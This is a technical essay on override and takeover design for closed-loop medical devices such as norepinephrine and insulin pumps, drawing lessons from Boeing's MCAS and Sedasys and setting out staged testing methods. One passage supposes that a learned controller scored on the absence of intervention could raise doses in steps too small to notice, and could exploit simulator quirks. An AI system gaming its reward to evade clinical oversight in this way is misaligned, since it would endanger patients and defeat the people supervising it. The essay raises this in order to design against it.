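| Notice the problem and reach the pump | 1 min 10 s | 10 min |
| Understand what is wrong | 30 s | 30 s |
| Switch to manual and raise the rate | 20 s | 20 s |
| Wait for the norepinephrine to work | 3 to 5 min | 3 to 5 min |
| Takeover time | 5 to 7 min | About 14 to 16 min |

The time for the drug to work comes from Felippe and colleagues. The nurse's ten minutes is the median time to respond to an alarm in the filmed children's hospital described earlier. The ten-minute tolerance and the shorter times are assumptions. The anaesthetist's first three steps add up to two minutes, a little quicker than the typical response described earlier.

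Only the anaesthetist is in time. A better button wouldn't help the nurse, because changing the rate instantly would save her only 20 seconds. A faster drug would save more time. An injection of phenylephrine works in one to three minutes, so an anaesthetist with a syringe ready could restore the pressure in three to five minutes, but on the ward the total would still be about 12 to 14 minutes.

The formula also gives the longest time the nurse can take to arrive. If norepinephrine needs up to five minutes and the other steps take 50 seconds, someone has to notice the problem and reach the bed within about four minutes. A ward that can't guarantee this should either have a fallback mode that is safe without anyone present or not run the loop.

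An anaesthetist takes much longer to notice a problem when the sensor is at fault. If the catheter reads falsely high and the controller cuts the norepinephrine, the monitor shows a normal pressure, and the anaesthetist may find out only when an arm cuff next inflates. If the cuff inflates every 15 minutes, that takes seven and a half minutes on average and up to 15, and the drug then needs time to take effect. Inflating the cuff every five minutes would help this patient more than any change to the override.

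How quickly a drug works also depends on whether it is raising or lowering blood pressure. In Sriram and colleagues' pigs, the average rise time (roughly, how long the pressure took to approach its target) was 2.25 minutes when norepinephrine raised it and one minute when clevidipine lowered it. If a loop has given too much clevidipine, the anaesthetist needs to know how long the drug's effect lasts after she stops it, which the rise time doesn't measure.

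Most of the figures in such a calculation are currently guesses. Felippe and colleagues point out that studies of blood-pressure loops often describe takeover delays in words rather than measuring them. When a device's fallback mode relies on a person, FDA expects the manufacturer to consider that person's reaction time, access to the controls and training. The University of York recommends rehearsing hazards in simulation and then in dry runs on the unit itself. Hospitals can collect their own figures during the dry runs, including how long it takes to find the nurse.

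### What an override cannot take back

Insulin acts so slowly that stopping the pump may not prevent harm from an excess dose already given. Suppose that by midnight a loop has given a sleeping woman 1.2 units too many. Her glucose is 100 mg/dL, and each unit lowers it by 50, so it will fall to 40. Assume that it falls by 20 mg/dL an hour whatever the pump does next.

Her alarm sounds at half past one, when her glucose reaches 70. Without treatment, it would reach 54, a serious low, 48 minutes later. If she takes ten minutes to wake and five to understand the alert and find some juice, and the sugar takes 15 to work, she corrects the problem in 30 minutes, with 18 to spare.

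If she presses "suspend" and goes back to sleep, her glucose will still fall below 54, because the button can't remove the 1.2 units already under her skin. The controller has probably suspended delivery already, in which case pressing the button changes nothing. In reality, withholding background insulin would lessen the last part of the fall, but mostly after the serious low has begun. The alert should tell her to take sugar, since that is the effective override for an insulin overdose.

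Because stopping comes too late for insulin already given, the dose limit has to allow for how long a person takes to stop the pump:

largest excess rate = tolerable fall / (fall per unit × time to stop the pump)

A patient whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit of insulin might tolerate a total fall of 30 mg/dL. If she would stop the pump within half an hour, the loop can safely exceed her needs by 30 / (50 × 0.5) = 1.2 units an hour. If she would take two hours because she is asleep, the limit drops to 0.3. Designers who set the cap and the override separately can easily miss that the safe cap depends on how quickly the patient would stop the pump.

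Errors with norepinephrine are easier to correct because the drug wears off quickly. But some of it remains in the tubing, and flushing the line pushes it into the patient all at once.

### Why an override should last

Take the partly blocked arterial catheter from the earlier example. The monitor shows 90 mmHg, but the true pressure is already at the target of 130, and the controller has raised the norepinephrine to 12 micrograms a minute. The anaesthetist checks with an arm cuff, gets a normal reading and turns the rate down to 6. The device treats her change as temporary and resumes automatic control after two minutes. What follows can be set out in steps:

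1. She rejected the dose because she had information that the controller lacked, the cuff reading.
2. Her override changed the infusion rate but not the catheter's reading, which is still 90.
3. When automatic control resumes, the controller calculates from the same reading and orders the same increases. At 0.5 micrograms a minute every minute, the rate is back at 12 after 12 minutes.
4. By then she is busy with the patient's breathing tube, because she thinks she has dealt with the pump.
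5. The rejected dose therefore reaches the patient a second time, with less supervision than the first time.

Step 2 is the weak point in this argument, because the reading sometimes does recover. If she had paused the loop to flush the line, the trace would have returned to normal within a minute and resuming would have been harmless. A device can detect that kind of recovery, but checking whether a steady, plausible reading is true takes a second sensor or a person, because the device has only the disputed reading.

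A lasting override avoids the problem because it holds until a person deliberately ends it or until an expiry time that person chose. A 60-second pause for a flush counts as lasting if the anaesthetist asked for 60 seconds. The two-minute timer in the example doesn't, because the manufacturer chose it and she may not have known about it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known case of automation undoing an override is MCAS, software on Boeing's 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It acted when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle.

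The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed two crashes using preliminary accident reports. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that when MCAS pushed the nose down, pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down again after five seconds.

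On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, the pilots reversed this, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. Later in the flight, it did so more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push, but not fully in the last few, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

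A different crew had flown the same aircraft on its previous flight, with the same fault. Their captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor. When he switched the motor back on to see what would happen, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected the motor again and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. This override lasted even though the faulty reading hadn't changed, and the aircraft landed safely.

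Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, shows that a lasting override can have serious drawbacks. The crew apparently used the cutout switches too, but the nose was already too low, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to fly level. The switches had also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder captured two brief electric trim inputs by a pilot, so the motor was probably connected again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down. All 157 people on board died. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes how the crew found it increasingly difficult, and eventually impossible, to oppose MCAS.

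The recorder can't show why the crew reconnected the motor, but they plausibly wanted their electric trim back. Switching off the automation should leave a person's own tools working. A norepinephrine pump in manual mode should still have its motor, its rate display and its alarms. Otherwise staff will be tempted to turn automatic control back on to get them.

The name of a mode can also mislead users. MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off, so pilots who thought they were flying by hand were sharing control with software. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted nose-down trim, but Boeing disabled this for MCAS. If an insulin pump keeps any automatic function running in manual mode, such as suspending insulin when glucose is low, the screen has to show that the function is on and the user has to be able to turn it off.

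Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted movement. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but did not reproduce the other effects of a faulty sensor, which in the real flights included a vibrating control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB concluded that the assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several alerts at once, and Indonesia's investigators reached a similar view in their final report. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the design guidance assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, and the Lion Air crew took longer. Tests of takeover time for a pump should therefore include all the alarms that the fault would set off.

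The comparison with medicine has limits. The crashes had several causes, including a design that relied on one sensor and pilots who had never heard of MCAS. An anaesthetist also usually has minutes to respond, while these pilots had seconds. But a medical device could be worse in one respect, because an anaesthetist whose pump resumes after 20 minutes has had time to stop thinking about it. MCAS came back so fast that the Lion Air crew could hardly have thought the problem was over.

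### A magnet over a defibrillator

Doctors may need to override an implanted defibrillator during surgery, because interference from an electric cautery can look like a dangerous heart rhythm and trigger a shock. With many models, a magnet taped to the skin over the device stops it from treating fast rhythms until someone removes the magnet. Depending on its model and settings, a device may respond differently or ignore the magnet, so the team has to check the device before relying on the magnet.

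The magnet is quick and needs no password. It is also hard to forget, because it is visible and someone has to take it off before the patient leaves. But it isn't a lasting override as defined here, since it can end without anyone deciding to end it. If the magnet slips under the surgical drapes when the team turns the patient, the defibrillator becomes active again, and the next burst of cautery could cause a shock.

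The alternative is to turn off the shock function with the manufacturer's programming equipment. The function then stays off even if the patient moves, but it also stays off after the operation. If nobody turns it back on, the patient goes home without protection and has no way of noticing.

For a short operation, the magnet's weakness is probably the better one to accept, because an unnecessary shock is painful and occasionally dangerous, but a missing shock can be fatal. The case for the magnet is weaker if the patient will be lying face down, because nobody can see or reach it. Either way, the theatre team needs an external defibrillator nearby, because the override has turned off the patient's own.

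### Forgotten and mistaken overrides

The main objection to lasting overrides is that people forget them, as the programmed defibrillator illustrates. An insulin user might pause automatic control for an afternoon run and go to bed with it still off. A day nurse might switch a norepinephrine loop to manual at ten to seven, and the night nurse might see a running pump and assume it is adjusting itself.

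A permanent status line helps in the nurse's case, particularly if it gives the reason: "Manual since 18:50, catheter suspected." The insulin user needs a reminder. It is better to remind people when the override starts to matter, such as at bedtime, at a change of shift or when glucose leaves its range, because an hourly reminder would soon become another alarm to ignore.

An expiry works well when the reason for the override has a natural end. The runner can choose to turn the loop off for three hours and let it restart by itself. If she turned it off because she distrusts the sensor, waiting won't fix the problem, so the device should offer no expiry and ask for a finger-prick test or a new sensor before the loop restarts.

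People also override machines that are right, as the doctors in Festor's simulation often would have, and a lasting override turns such a mistake into hours of manual control. Whether it is still worth having depends on a comparison:

share of overrides that are right × harm from repeating the bad dose > share that are wrong × harm from extra manual control

If only 3% of overrides are right, making them last is justified only if repeating a bad dose would be about 32 times as harmful as the extra manual control. That 3% is roughly the earlier estimate from that simulation. If half of overrides are right, repeating a bad dose only has to be more harmful than the extra manual control.

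The true share is probably much higher than 3%, because the doctors in the simulation had to judge every dose, while someone who takes control of a pump has usually seen something wrong. Manual control in theatre is also ordinary care by a trained person, so a mistaken override there does little harm. The objection is stronger at home, where the pump's preset rate may be a year out of date. A narrow override, such as "no correction doses until morning", is often better for an insulin user because the pump can still suspend insulin if her glucose falls.

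It makes more sense to let people stop automatic control with one press, and to ask questions when they want to restart it, than to ask "Are you sure?" before every override. Asking before every override would prevent a few mistakes, but it would delay correct overrides when speed matters most.

### Handing control to a person

When automatic control ends, the pump needs a rate to run at for the seconds or minutes before someone sets one. Suppose the loop is giving 9 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute and the manual screen still holds a setting of 5 from that morning. If switching to manual restores the 5, the dose drops by almost half just as the anaesthetist takes over.

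Manual mode should normally start at the current rate, unless she is taking over because that rate is wrong. If the controller has just jumped from 8 to 14, continuing at 14 prolongs the error. The screen could show both figures, "now 14, average of last 15 minutes 8", and let her choose either with one press.

The FDA recommends that nothing impede a safe takeover when the device is in a fallback mode. A message that covers the screen until someone presses "OK" would impede a takeover, as would a menu that locks while the software restarts.

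### Returning to automatic control

Re-engagement, the return from manual to automatic control, can change the dose suddenly. Suppose a PID controller uses the formula given earlier, with Kp at 0.1 and Ki at 0.05 per minute. The pressure is steady at 10 mmHg below the target, and the anaesthetist has set the pump to 8 micrograms a minute. If the controller restarts with its accumulated error at zero, it sets the dose to 0.1 × 10 = 1 microgram a minute, and the pressure collapses. If it restarts with an accumulated error of 2,600 mmHg-minutes from before the override, it sets the dose to 0.1 × (10 + 0.05 × 2,600) = 14 micrograms a minute.

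Engineers avoid the jump by working backwards from the current rate. The total that gives exactly 8 is:

(8 / 0.1 − 10) / 0.05 = 1,400 mmHg-minutes

The controller starts from that figure and adjusts gradually from there.

The controller also mustn't compensate for the override afterwards. Suppose the surgeon wanted a pressure of 100 mmHg for 20 minutes, and the anaesthetist provided it in manual mode without changing the loop's target of 130. If the controller keeps adding up the gap in the background, it accumulates 30 × 20 = 600 mmHg-minutes. When the loop restarts, that total alone adds 0.1 × 0.05 × 600 = 3 micrograms a minute to the infusion rate, even though the low pressure was deliberate. The device should discard the error accumulated during the override and prompt the anaesthetist to confirm the target, because she may want a new one.

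Even with the correct starting rate, the controller can deliver a burst of treatment if the patient's pressure is far from the target. In a computer model, Sriram and colleagues gave the controller a series of intermediate targets that approached the final one quickly at first and then more slowly. They wanted to avoid correcting blood pressure too fast in conditions such as stroke, but the same method would suit restarting the controller. The first target would be the patient's current pressure, so the controller would have no gap to close when it restarts.

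As at the first start, the controller also needs a record of what people gave by hand, and FDA recommends that the device prompt the user for this before automatic mode resumes. For insulin, the controller needs the time of the dose as well as the amount. Suppose a woman's pump fails, she injects 2 units with a pen, and an hour later she starts a new pump. Her glucose is now 200, her target is 110, and each unit lowers glucose by 50. If insulin wears off evenly over four hours (a simplification), 1.5 units are still active.

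correct dose = (200 − 110) / 50 − 1.5 = 0.3 units

Without the entry, the controller gives 1.8 units. Together with the 1.5 already working, that lowers her glucose by 165, to 35. Entering the dose as just given is a much safer mistake, because the controller then subtracts the full 2 units and gives no correction. She should also enter any sugar she took for a low, so that the controller doesn't treat the resulting rise as a need for insulin.

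Some controllers adapt to the patient by comparing doses with their effects, and an override can corrupt that comparison. If the woman's pump records no insulin for an hour while the pen injection lowers her glucose, an adaptive controller could calculate that she hardly needs insulin and give too little for days. The simplest protection is to exclude manual periods from adaptation unless someone has entered every dose.

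Using overrides as training data for a learned controller creates a harder problem. Many overrides will be mistakes, and software trained to treat them all as expert corrections would learn to avoid good doses that surprise people. Worse, software that scores higher when nobody intervenes could learn to raise a dose in steps too small to attract attention. None of the published studies described here reports this behavior in a medical device, but it would raise the software's score. The device should therefore not learn from overrides while it is treating patients. Developers can instead study the records, decide which overrides were right, and test any change as a new version.

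FDA suggests logging mode switches, entries at the user interface and the number of clinician interventions. Felippe and colleagues want studies to report how often people override a loop and why. A count alone is hard to interpret, since few overrides could mean that the controller works well or that the supervisor isn't paying attention. They also want each hospital to decide in advance who watches the loop, what should trigger a takeover and how staff document it. York's guidance adds that hospitals should review incidents and near misses in which the handover went wrong.

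Whoever restarts the loop should stay and watch it for a few cycles. The captain on the earlier Lion Air flight was looking for the fault, so he learned within moments that it was still there.

### Access, locks and tampering

Anyone responsible for the patient, including an agency nurse on her first shift, should be able to take the device out of automatic control without a code, because entering one delays the takeover. Changing the target, raising a dose cap or restarting the loop can require a code, since a short delay there seldom hurts anyone.

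Free access lets people use an override when they shouldn't. A confused patient may press buttons, and a child may suspend an insulin pump because it is annoying her at school. But locking the control would also stop a teacher from using it in an emergency. A better answer is to let the child suspend the pump and have the system alert her parents, since the effects of a short interruption are usually mild and her parents have time to respond.

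The FDA asks manufacturers to consider whether patients can change the target and whether technicians or others can configure the device. A technician who lengthens an alarm delay or widens a dose limit on one pump can invalidate the hospital's takeover calculation, so the device should show when its settings differ from the approved ones.

Remote control creates similar risks. A parent who can suspend a child's pump from a phone may save ten minutes, but an attacker might use the same connection to restart insulin that the wearer has stopped. One safeguard is to let remote commands stop or reduce treatment but never end an override made on the device itself. Stopping norepinephrine can kill the patient, so remote commands shouldn't be able to stop or reduce it. The override control on the pump has to work when the network is down.

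## Testing the system and introducing it in steps

Developers and hospitals can introduce a closed-loop system in stages, so that inexpensive tests find most faults before the system is used on patients. Testing with a simulated patient, for example, can reveal that a controller restarts at the wrong infusion rate after an override.

The table gives one possible sequence for a norepinephrine loop. FDA recommends many of the bench and computer tests in it but makes no specific recommendations on clinical studies, because the devices differ so much. The criteria in the table are therefore suggestions. A team should write down its own criteria before each step, because people easily explain away a failure once they have seen it.

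| Step | What the team measures | Pass | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual patients | Time in range, lowest pressure, highest dose | Safe in every plausible patient, including the worst cases | Growing oscillation, or an unexplained dangerous dose |
| Real hardware, simulated patient | Delays, dose ordered against dose delivered | Close match with the virtual results | Longer delays than the controller can tolerate |
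| Deliberate faults | Dose after each fault, time to the alarm | A safe fallback before harm could develop | A dangerous dose with no alarm |
| Simulated takeovers | Takeover time, wrong actions | Every user in time, over enough tests | Any failure, until the team has removed its cause |
| Silent mode | Proposed doses, lost signal, false alarms | Reviewers find no dangerous proposal | Frequent signal loss, or proposals unsafe for one group of patients |
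| Advice only | Refusals and their reasons | Few refusals that reviewers judge correct | The same justified refusal again and again |
| Confirmed actions | Time to confirm, dose delivered | The pump delivers exactly what the user confirmed | Confirmations too fast for anyone to have looked |
| Supervised closed loop | Low pressure, overrides, takeovers | At least as safe as manual control | Serious harm that the loop may have caused |
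| Wider use | The same measures, ward by ward | Results hold in each new place | Worse results, or nobody free to supervise |

Some devices should skip a stage. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, describe similar stages for hospital AI and point out that they need not follow in order and that more automation isn't always the goal. A version of Rinehart's controller that waited for confirmation would have to make slower, larger changes, so its results would be weak evidence about the version that acts without waiting. Its developers might reasonably go straight from testing it as an advisory system to running it as a supervised loop with an extra person at the bedside.

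### How to build a virtual patient

A virtual patient is a set of equations with numbers filled in for one imaginary person. In *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*, Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues (2024) call the equations the baseline model. Some of its numbers are the same for every patient, and others vary.

Chalumuri, Arabidarrehdor and colleagues (2024), in *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response*, built virtual patients for testing automatic fluid systems. Two of their equations are:

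change in blood volume = fluid infused − fluid lost − fluid moving into the tissues

blood pressure = heart rate × stroke volume × resistance of the vessels

Stroke volume is the amount of blood the heart pumps with each beat. Further equations describe how the heart and vessels respond to bleeding, and virtual patients differ in the strength of those responses.

In an invented example, two patients start with a heart rate of 80, a stroke volume of 0.07 litres and a resistance of 16, so their pressure is 80 × 0.07 × 16, or about 90 mmHg. Both bleed until stroke volume falls to 0.045 litres. In the first patient, heart rate rises to 110 and resistance to 17, so pressure falls only to 84. In the second, heart rate rises only to 90 and resistance stays at 16, so pressure falls to 65. A controller that measures only pressure would treat these two patients very differently after the same bleed.

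To get realistic values for the model, Chalumuri and colleagues used 27 sets of measurements from 22 sheep that had lost blood and received fluid. For each set, they searched for the 22 values that made the model's output fit the animal's haematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood), heart rate, stroke volume and pressure.

A team then needs many more patients than it has measured, and Pathmanathan and colleagues describe four ways to get them. The team can use the fitted copies of real subjects as they are, alter the copies (by adding a disease, for example), draw new values from the distribution found among the copies, or draw them from distributions in published studies. The last way is the easiest and probably the riskiest, because those studies seldom report which values occur together. Drawing each value separately can produce patients who couldn't exist and miss common combinations.

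The next step is a test on subjects not used in the fitting. Chalumuri's team used 12 pigs, which were anaesthetised, unlike the sheep, and bled on a different schedule. For each pig, the team found the virtual patient that resembled it most. The average error of these best matches was below 12%.

That is a good result, but it shows only that the virtual group included a patient like each pig. Such patients may be more or less common in the group than in life, so a controller that does well in 95% of the virtual patients can't be assumed to do well in 95% of real ones. The model also doesn't include drugs, so a norepinephrine loop would need an extended version with its own validation.

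### What a virtual patient cannot show

The best-known virtual patients are those in the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator. In 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. It contained 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children.

The simulator also had gaps. The 2008 version underestimated low glucose, the danger that worries insulin users most. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* explains that the 2013 version changed how insulin acts at low glucose and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Neither version varied the body's sensitivity to insulin over the day, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that the 2017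 version corrected this and added the dawn phenomenon, a rise in glucose in the early morning. Before that, a controller could pass in all 300 virtual people and still be untested on the dawn phenomenon when it was first used in a real person.

Running more virtual patients doesn't help test for anything the simulation leaves out, such as an effect missing from the equations, torn tubing or a nurse who silences an alarm.

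Testing a controller on the model it was designed with is a subtler mistake. A predictive controller will look excellent if the simulated patient obeys the same equations the controller uses to make predictions. FDA expects the test model to differ from the design model, usually by being more detailed, and wants developers to compare the test model with data they didn't use to build it. A separate test model is even more important for a learned controller, which can learn to exploit the quirks of the simulator it trains in.

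Simulation can give each virtual patient the same bleed twice, once with the closed-loop system and once with a simulated nurse, a comparison that no trial can make. But a team can also delete virtual patients whose behaviour looks impossible, and it will be tempted to classify patients the controller harmed that way. The team should make any deletions before anyone runs the controller.

### Real hardware and deliberate faults

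The next test uses the real controller, pump and sensor connections, with a computer simulating only the patient. Equipment measures what the pump delivers, the computer calculates the resulting blood pressure, and a signal generator sends the monitor a signal representing that pressure. FDA warns that the test equipment adds its own delays and errors, which the team has to measure and allow for.

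Some test benches replace part of the simulation with a physical fluid circuit. The one in *An Automated Hardware-in-Loop Testbed for Evaluating Hemorrhagic Shock Resuscitation Controllers* pumps fluid round the circuit in pulses, and a real transducer measures the pressure. It can imitate a tourniquet slipping, which is a good test because the bleeding restarts just as the controller has begun to reduce the fluid.

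Hardware tests find problems that a pure simulation leaves out, such as a pump that fails to carry out every hundredth command, but they run in real time. Suppose a team wants to test 20 faults at five severities, at four moments, in 50 simulated patients. At half an hour each, these 20,000 runs would take over a year on one bench, while a computer might finish them overnight in simulation. The team can simulate all 20,000 and repeat the worst hundred on the bench, which takes 50 hours.

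The fault list should come from the hazard analysis and include pairs of faults, because a closed tap is more dangerous if the signal drops out just as someone reopens it. The team should judge each run by the dose that reaches the patient, so a run fails if the alarm sounds only after the overdose.

The device can't detect some faults, such as a transducer at the wrong height. For these faults, the loop passes the test if the patient would stay safe until the next scheduled blood pressure reading with an arm cuff. If the patient would be at risk before then, the test shows how often cuff readings are needed.

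### Takeovers and the rule of three

When a manufacturer's instructions rely on a user to notice danger and step in, FDA wants test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. The test participants should have the same training that real users will get, because better training could help them catch problems that real users would miss.

A test of how quickly staff take over from the loop should introduce the fault without warning, after the loop has worked well for an hour or two and while the participant has other work to do. The slowest takeovers matter more than the median. If a patient can tolerate 10 minutes of low pressure and the median takeover takes 6, the device may still be unsafe, because one nurse in ten might need 12.

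Suppose 60 nurses each do one test and all succeed. The true failure rate could still be about 5%. To see why, call the failure rate p. The chance that all 60 succeed is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 60 times. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, which gives p = 4.9%

If a system passes every test, dividing three by the number of tests gives an approximate upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that failures are rarer than 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure, and showing that they are rarer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

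Whether 5% is acceptable depends on how often people have to take over. If ten loops run round the clock and each has a real fault every 1,000 hours, the hospital will have a fault about every four days. At a 5% failure rate, a takeover will fail about once every 12 weeks.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Six nurses doing ten tests each provide much less evidence than 60 nurses doing one each, because a nurse who misunderstands the screen once will probably do so again. Participants in a simulator also know that something is likely to go wrong, so the failure rate on a real night shift could be higher than the calculated limit.

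If a nurse fails the fortieth test because two buttons look alike, the manufacturer should change the buttons and restart the count from zero, because the 39 earlier successes were with the old design.

### Silent mode, advice and the first automatic doses

In silent mode, the controller reads patients' live signals and records what it would have done, while clinicians treat the patients as usual. Poursoltan and colleagues use this stage to check performance in different groups of patients and estimate how many alerts to expect. For a norepinephrine loop, it is also the first realistic test of signal quality, because errors such as raising the bed without moving the transducer occur in a simulator only if they are scripted.

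The rule of three applies to hours as well as tests. After 300 hours without a particular signal fault, the fault's true rate could still be one in 100 hours.

A PID controller running silently is prone to windup, because nobody gives the doses it calculates. If a patient's pressure stays 10 mmHg below the controller's target for two hours because the anaesthetist is happy with it there, the proposed rate ends up 6 micrograms a minute higher (0.1 × 0.05 × 1,200, with the constants used earlier). Reviewers would see a dangerous proposal that the real loop might never make. The software should reset to the pump's actual rate at each step and propose only the next change.

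Even then, silent mode can't reveal oscillation, because the patient never receives the controller's doses. The advice and confirmation stages begin to test for oscillation, but only if clinicians accept most of the proposed doses.

During the advice stage, the reasons clinicians give for refusing advice are more useful than the number of refusals. Ten refusals because "the surgeon is about to unclamp the artery" point to information that the controller lacks and may always lack. The team may then decide not to move on to confirmation or closed-loop control for that operation.

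The team should supervise the loop more closely when it first runs by itself than they will later. They can start in the daytime with stable patients and an investigator who stays beside the pump and has no other duties. Removing the investigator is a separate step with its own criteria, because it changes how quickly somebody notices a fault. Most of the blood-pressure trials described earlier never took this step.

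### How insulin systems took on more

Manufacturers automated insulin pumps one kind of action at a time. Medtronic introduced a pump in Europe in 2009 that could suspend insulin when the sensor showed low glucose, and FDA approved a US version in 2013. Later models suspended insulin earlier, when they predicted low glucose. The MiniMed 670G, which FDA approved in 2016, could also raise and lower background insulin. Tandem's Control-IQ followed in the US at the end of 2019 and added automatic correction doses.

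With each addition, a falsely high reading could do more harm. The table shows the eventual effect of an hour-long sensor error on someone who needs 0.8 units of background insulin an hour and whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL for each extra unit. In this example, the pump can at most double the background rate and gives one correction of 1.2 units.

| What the pump may do | Reading falsely low | Reading falsely high |
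|---|---|---|
| Suspend insulin | Glucose up to 40 higher | No extra insulin |
| Also adjust background insulin | Up to 40 higher | Up to 40 lower |
| Also give corrections | Up to 40 higher | Up to 100 lower |

For that reason, it was sensible to start with suspension. If a suspending pump missed a real low, the wearer was no worse off than with an ordinary pump, provided she didn't rely on it to suspend. The first suspending pumps also resumed insulin delivery after two hours if nobody intervened, which limited this person's glucose rise to about 80 mg/dL.

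Competing companies built these systems with different sensors and controllers, and no single team planned the sequence of trials. Success with one product was therefore only indirect evidence for the next. Many people stopped using the 670G, which showed that a device can pass its safety tests and still be too much work to live with.

Automated insulin delivery is now in everyday use, but mealtime doses still depend on the wearer. A meal requires a large dose before glucose has risen much, so a pump that delivered it without the wearer's input would have to rely on a guess, and the effects of insulin are hard to reverse.

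### Sedasys

Sedasys was a machine for sedating people during colonoscopy and examinations of the upper gut. It was designed to let a gastroenterologist and a nurse give propofol, a drug whose US label restricts its use to people trained in general anaesthesia. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes the machine and an unusually careful series of tests.

The doctor or nurse chose the infusion rate. The machine could reduce or stop the drug by itself, much like an insulin pump that can only suspend delivery automatically. It paused the infusion when oxygen saturation fell to 92% and later resumed it at a lower rate. If the patient stopped breathing or oxygen fell further, it stopped the propofol until a person restarted the infusion. It also prompted the patient, by sound and vibration, to squeeze a handset, and limited increases in the rate according to the response.

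Ethicon, the Johnson & Johnson company that developed it, began with prototypes in groups of about ten patients. Two studies with 96 patients followed, in two stages. In the first, an anaesthesiologist operated the machine, and in the second, the endoscopy team operated it while an anaesthesiologist watched. After these studies, Ethicon ran a trial with 1,000 patients at eight centres, without an anaesthesiologist present.

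One of the 96 patients had been unresponsive for two minutes. In the large trial, patients having colonoscopies spent less time short of oxygen with Sedasys than with the usual drugs, but unintended deep sedation was more common. A stage with 96 patients can suggest such a problem but is too small to confirm it or rule it out.

The FDA approved the machine in May 2013, more than five years after the application, and restricted it to fairly healthy adults having these two procedures. An anaesthesia professional also had to be available on site. Ethicon could try to have the on-site requirement removed by completing two more studies.

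In the first, 866 patients would have sedation in routine practice while researchers recorded every response to an oxygen alarm. One confirmed failure to respond would be enough to keep the restriction.

The second study would count how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue a patient's breathing. It needed 7,430 patients to show with 99% confidence that the rate was no higher than one in 1,000. The rule of three would give 3,000, but it uses 95% confidence and assumes there are no rescues, whereas this study could continue after one rescue if poor training hadn't caused it. With one rescue in 7,430 patients, the upper end of a 99% confidence interval is almost exactly one in 1,000.

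In March 2016, Ethicon announced it was leaving the Sedasys business. Gapinski (2016) quotes the company as wanting to concentrate on "high growth and strategic" products, and reports that it denied any safety concern. Sales had been disappointing, and Johnson & Johnson was restructuring its device business. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia*, also attributes the withdrawal to high costs and poor market acceptance.

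Payment rules made Sedasys more expensive for clinics than an anaesthesia professional, even though its cost per case was lower. According to Gapinski, Sedasys cost $150 to $200 a case and a professional $600 to $2,000. But the professional billed separately, while the machine's supplies came out of the clinic's fixed fee for the procedure. One hospital also found that the machine took longer to set up, and reserved it for patients who were hard to sedate by other methods.

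The restrictions probably hurt as well, because they excluded many patients and required clinics to keep on site the specialist they hoped to do without. In effect, the business case depended on the machine being allowed to work without these restrictions, a step it hadn't yet passed.

The FDA lists both follow-up studies as terminated, so it seems nobody established whether the specialist could safely leave. One hospital told Gapinski that it was pleased with the machine after more than 8,000 procedures. That is more than the second study required, but the hospital's satisfaction doesn't show how often someone had to rescue a patient.

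Closed-loop sedation hasn't become routine since. In *The Future of Anesthesia* (October 2025), Cole, Cannesson and Warner, who are enthusiasts, still described closed-loop systems as part of the "workstations of the future". Cannesson co-founded Sironis, the company behind one of the blood-pressure controllers described earlier.

Wider use also exposed a fault unrelated to sedation. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* records a 2015 recall, in FDA's most serious class, after disinfecting methods that weren't in the instructions damaged the control unit's plastic. Staff in a busy clinic clean equipment with whatever they use for everything else, so a trial team that follows the manual won't discover this kind of damage.

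### Training, drills and staffing

A hospital that starts using a loop takes over some of the work of testing it. Staff leave, pumps age, and the patients change.

The FDA suggests letting trainees experience complacency, automation bias and failed alarms for themselves. For example, an instructor could run a simulated loop without faults for an hour, then let the catheter drift with no alarm. A nurse who learns that she missed the drift for 15 minutes will probably remember that better than a slide about complacency.

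Real incidents make good drills. *Surgeon Training in Telerobotic Surgery via a Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator* describes a team that read almost 1,500 accident reports about a surgical robot, sorted the common hazards into three groups and built them into a simulator as software faults. A team testing an automated insulin system could do the same with the sensor and pump recalls described earlier. Its first drill might simulate a leaking pump that records every dose as delivered.

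Drills also let a hospital estimate how often takeovers fail. If it runs 100 unannounced drills in a year and none fails, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% for the failure rate, with the same cautions as before.

Staffing has to allow for several loops failing together. Suppose a network fault stops four norepinephrine loops at once, and one nurse has to respond. She reaches the first bed after one minute and spends two minutes on each patient, including the walk to the next, so she arrives at one, three, five and seven minutes. By the earlier calculation, somebody has to be at the pump within about four minutes. She reaches only the first two patients in time, so she can't safely cover all four unless the fallback keeps the others safe for longer.

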